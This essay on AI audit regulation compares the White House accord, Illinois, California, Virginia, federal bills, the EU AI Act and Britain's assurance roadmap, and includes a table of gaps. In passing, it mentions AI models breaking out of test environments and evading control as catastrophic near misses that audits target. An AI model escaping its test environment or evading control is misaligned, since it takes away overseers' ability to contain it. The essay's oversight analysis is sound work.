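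Common harms may also be a poor guide to catastrophic ones. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company treated improving personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But precautions that prevent falls and cuts do little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. An AI regime could make the same mistake if it counted only unwanted purchases and deleted files. It also needs to count near misses that resemble the disasters it is meant to prevent, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or a filter against biological weapons failing without anyone noticing.

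## How AI audit rules in the United States and Europe measure up

Most AI audit rules had not taken effect by December 2026, so nobody can judge them yet by repeat checks or by the harm they prevent. This section instead asks whether each regime has all its parts, as ICAO does for aviation oversight. A condition counts as met if the written rules contain a provision that would fulfill it for the companies they cover, partly met if a provision would fulfill some of it, and absent otherwise. These marks assess only the written rules, which may not work in practice, as with New York City's hiring law, which also provided for auditors, deadlines and fines.

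### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have if they train and deploy frontier models:

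1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

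This is a sensible design. It applies during training as well as after release, so it should reach models that only a company's own staff use. Two of the four layers also deal with correction, which New York City's law left out.

The accord's weakness is that nobody outside the companies can enforce it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called it a formal version of industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

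The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

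The accord also does not define a qualified auditor, as Desai noted. A company could claim to have kept its promise whether it hired an accounting firm with no AI staff, the consultancy that designed its controls, or METR.

The December statement also blurs the auditor's role. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a promise to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the company monitors safety and the auditor assesses how well the company does it. An auditor that did both would be assessing its own monitoring.

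### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois went much further, becoming the first state to require an audit every year. The bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no comparable audit requirement in California or New York law, though Capitol News Illinois reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to apply.

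The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2028, if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months holds, models will by then handle tasks about twelve times as long as they could in December 2026.

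#### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them.

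The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that evades control. An auditor could therefore ignore a model's tendency to make lonely users dependent on it. A company with revenue of $400 million needs no audit, even if its model is dangerous.

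The framework has to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but the act sets none itself. The auditor therefore largely checks whether the developer keeps its own promises. A developer can change an inconvenient threshold as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The auditor also has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI.

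The act does not require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could read the developer's test results, confirm that the developer followed its own procedure and report substantial compliance. Such an audit is a useful check on the developer's conduct, but only an indirect check on whether its models are safe.

#### Access, independence and publication

The access rule is the best part of the act. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no copies. The act doesn't mention interviews or direct access to models, so auditors may have to argue that these count as necessary materials.

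Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier safety. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It has no waiting period for people who recently worked for the developer, though the report must name everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

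The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. If the most damaging evidence is a trade secret, the attorney general, who decides whether to sue, will presumably have to obtain it some other way.

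#### Fines

The report must include recommendations if the auditor finds material deviations, but the act contains no express duty to follow them. Breaking the safety framework is itself an offence, however, so a bad finding could still lead to a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

For a company at the $500 million threshold, these fines equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour. In the earlier example, a developer made an extra $50 million by ignoring a finding and releasing its model a month early. Even if the state were certain to fine it $1 million, the developer would still gain $49 million.

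A good audit could easily cost $1 million, so a company that skips one might pay no more in fines for a first offence than it would have paid for the audit. Bad publicity and the higher fine for repeat offences make this a poor long-term plan, but the fine alone gives little reason to comply.

The lead auditor has to sign the report, but no body licenses the auditors or inspects their work. The act makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it, so if lawmakers later gave the agency the job of inspecting audits, a way to pay for it would already exist.

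### California and Virginia: rules for assessors

California has done nearly the reverse of Illinois. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may assess AI, but neither requires developers to be assessed.

#### SB 813

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk. The agency must consider an applicant's staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and must write procedures for suspending or removing a designated organization. Applicants may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but may not link the fee to the result.

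An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created a separate state commission on AI standards and safety. That commission appears in the title of a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no such commission, and it states that nobody has to hire a verification organization to develop or sell AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

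If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law lets a court consider that the system was audited under a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This is sensible because it gives a developer some credit for a real audit without full protection from liability.

#### AB 1405

The second law sets up a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses controls that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

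Its independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate systems they helped design. Former employees of the company who had a material role in the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way.

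The report has to list what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access or evidence. The auditor also has to suggest a fix for each deficiency where appropriate. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, send it to the state or act on it.

That secrecy also weakens oversight of auditors. The agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, and can then remove it from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. But outsiders can hardly complain about a report they have never seen, so most complaints would have to come from the auditor's staff or clients. The law helps by protecting employees who report violations, but clients have little reason to report an auditor for being too lenient. New York City also relied mainly on complaints to enforce its hiring law, with poor results.

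Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them. This avoids duplication, but the board would need people who can judge whether an accountant's test of a frontier model was sound.

#### Virginia's study

Virginia has ordered only a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations would be feasible. If the commission favours one, it must also consider licensing and which state agency could run it. Its report was due by November 1, 2026. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for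 third-party audits*).

### Proposals in Congress

No US federal law requires an audit of frontier AI. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compared the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Federal proposals differ in how the government would use its power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

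These proposals improve on the state laws most in correction, because a developer can't treat a blocked release as a business expense, as it can a $1 million fine. Government evaluation would also remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks its own auditor, but it would need skilled staff and a budget. If a regulator could block a model but had no binding standard to apply, it would have to defend each decision from scratch.

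The plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) overlaps with the bills. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period would give assessors time before a decision, which they rarely have. METR's review of Anthropic took 77 days, so a review of that size could just about fit if it began on the first day with access already agreed. A company could also use the period to do other work on the next model, so the delay might set it back by less than the full waiting period.

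### The European Union: mostly self-assessment for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the high-risk rules, a developer has to show that its system complies before selling it. Article 43 sets out two ways to do this.

Under *internal control*, the developer examines its own quality management and technical documents and declares that the system complies, with no outside review required first. Alternatively, the developer can hire a notified body, as in the medical device rules, to review the same material and issue a certificate if satisfied.

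The act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including education, hiring, credit, policing and migration, developers use internal control. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), a developer may choose internal control if it has fully applied the harmonised European standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. If it hasn't, or if no such standards or specifications exist, the developer needs a notified body. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products.

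The rule for biometrics is slightly odd because it requires developers to get an outside assessment while the European standards are unfinished, then lets them certify themselves once the standards are ready. Clear standards make self-assessment easier to check later, but Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that a company can misjudge its own product even when the rules are detailed.

Where the act requires a notified body, its rules are fairly strong. The notified body gets full access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the developer's aren't convincing. It can examine the model itself only after other methods have failed. Certificates last up to four years for the eight listed areas and up to five for AI in regulated products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must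 suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline.

Unlike most of the other regimes, the AI Act has a working design for overseeing assessors, in which national authorities approve notified bodies, monitor them and can remove them. But a lot depends on how closely the authorities supervise, since Europe also had authorities supervising notified bodies when Poly Implant Prothèse was selling its fraudulent breast implants. The developer also chooses its notified body, except in some policing and immigration cases, where a public authority does the assessment.

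The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the highest fine in Illinois.

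### The European Union: outside evaluators for frontier models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and attack their own models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The act itself does not require an outside assessor.

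The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before it goes on the market, with two exceptions.

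A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The developer can also skip it after searching early enough for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finding none. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

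Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since a minor update shouldn't need a full review and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies. A company that offered poor access or a very short timetable might attract no suitable applicants. The AI Office's proposed checklist for evaluators, if adopted, would make it harder to reject good candidates as unqualified.

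The code does better than Illinois on timing because it ties the outside evaluation to a model's release rather than a calendar date. Developers also generally have to update their reports on their most capable models every six months. The reports and the evaluators' findings go to the AI Office.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model when the documents aren't enough or when it suspects a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

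The Commission's power to appoint experts allows someone other than the developer to choose the assessor. Neither the accord nor the state laws provide for this, and the Gujarat trial suggests that it is worth having. But the Commission doesn't have to use this power, and if it does so only after something has gone wrong, evaluators picked by the developers will still do the routine checks.

### Britain: building a profession first

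Britain has concentrated on the supply of assessors. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which identified problems with the quality of assurance, the skills of assessors and their access to information. The department planned to convene a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information assessors need. These could later support professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

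The roadmap places no duty on developers and gives assessors no legal rights. It therefore mainly addresses one of the six conditions, competent and impartial assessors, and lays some groundwork for others. The AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but its access depends on agreements with the companies.

Building up the supply of auditors before requiring audits could help avoid a shortage like that of notified bodies after Europe tightened its medical device rules. But if nobody has to buy an audit, firms have little reason to train auditors, and the resulting shortage can then become an argument against requiring audits.

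### The regimes side by side

The table leaves out Virginia because it has ordered only a study, and the federal proposals because none is law. "EU frontier" combines the act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models with the code, which binds only the companies that signed it.

| Condition | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU high-risk | EU frontier | UK roadmap |
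|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Absent: companies set their own | Partly: list of framework topics, but no thresholds (s. 10(a)) | Partly: criteria for assessors due by 2028 (SB 813, § 8898.1) | Partly: legal requirements (Arts. 8–15), standards unfinished | Partly: common process, but developers set risk limits (code) | Absent: code of ethics planned |
| Scope and access | Partly: covers training and deployment; no access right | Partly: necessary materials (s. 10(d)(1)), catastrophic risks only | Absent: no duty to be assessed (SB 813, § 8898.4) | Partly: strong access (Annex VII), but few systems need it | Partly: outside evaluation (code), Commission access (Art. 92) | Absent: guidance planned |
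| Valid and current evidence | Absent: no method or schedule for the auditor | Partly: yearly, with methods disclosed (s. 10(d)) | Partly: auditors must disclose gaps (AB 1405, § 11549.83) | Partly: new assessment after major changes (Art. 43) | Partly: tests before release, six-monthly updates (code) | Absent: research fund only |
| Impartial and competent assessors | Absent: "independent" undefined | Partly: limits on fees and interests (s. 10(d)) | Partly: 12-month wait, no self-review (AB 1405, § 11549.83) | Partly: independence rules (Art. 31), but developer usually chooses | Partly: qualified evaluators, unless none found (code) | Absent: skills framework planned |
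| Oversight of assessors | Absent | Absent | Partly: registry and removal, driven by complaints (AB 1405, § 11549.84) | Met: approval, monitoring and removal (Arts. 28–37) | Absent: checklist not adopted | Absent: certification under discussion |
| Reporting and enforcement | Partly: board committee must see problems fixed; no penalties | Partly: redacted report and small fines (ss. 10(d), 25) | Absent: report goes to the audited company | Partly: certificate can be withdrawn (Art. 44), but findings stay private | Partly: large fines and withdrawal (Arts. 93, 101), mostly at the Commission's discretion | Absent |

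Only one of the 36 entries is "met", and it applies to notified bodies, which most high-risk systems don't need. Some of the marks are debatable. A stricter reader could mark the accord's last entry "absent" because the board committee answers to nobody outside the company. A more generous reader could mark Illinois "met" on access if auditors do get the interviews and models they ask for.

The regimes have different gaps, so their lawmakers could learn from each other. Illinois requires audits but has nobody to check the auditors. California will have a registry of auditors, though it won't require anyone to hire one. The registry covers audits of compliance with "state law", which presumably means California's own, so an auditor working only under the Illinois act wouldn't need to register.

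### Cost, overlap and capture

Supporters of these laws mostly argue by analogy with other industries. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois act in the House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, where governments built safeguards without banning the technology. The Transparency Coalition makes the comparison with accounting, and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse as proof that auditors put their reputations at risk. But Andersen's reputation didn't stop it from approving Enron's books.

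Cost is a weak objection to the Illinois act. Even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that needs one only about 0.2% of its revenue. Staff time and delayed releases could add much more, but the act doesn't make a developer wait for the audit before releasing a model. Cost is a stronger objection to Europe's high-risk rules, which also apply to small companies, and it is probably one reason the EU relies so much on internal control.

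Overlapping audit requirements are a more serious concern. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. A large developer could soon need one auditor for the accord, another for Illinois and an evaluator for the European code, all asking for much the same records.

The laws already contain some ways to reduce duplicate audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal document requires independent audits at least about as strict as the state's. A voluntary pledge like the accord would probably not qualify. California's SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits done for other purposes if they meet its requirements. A developer could also commission one audit to the strictest standard and reuse it, although some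 duplication is useful.

Citizen Portal, which summarises public meetings, reported that California's Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber warned that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and distrust.

The Chamber had a point. From 2029, auditors must display their registration number in every advertisement for covered audits, while the statement that registration is not an endorsement appears on the state's website, so customers will see the number first and may never see the disclaimer. But mature standards could take years, and the registry at least records who the auditors are and which standards they apply. The same law lets the agency adopt further professional standards, so it could fix much of this problem before 2029.

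People on opposite sides of the debate worry about regulatory capture. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The usual complaint is that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. The Illinois act largely avoids this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit, although the exemption leaves a gap in the act's scope.

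The opposite worry is that the companies will write rules that are too easy for themselves. The accord's six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and they will also choose the auditors and decide how much of the results to publish. California's arrangement seems better because its working groups must include AI safety experts as well as engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency makes the final decision.
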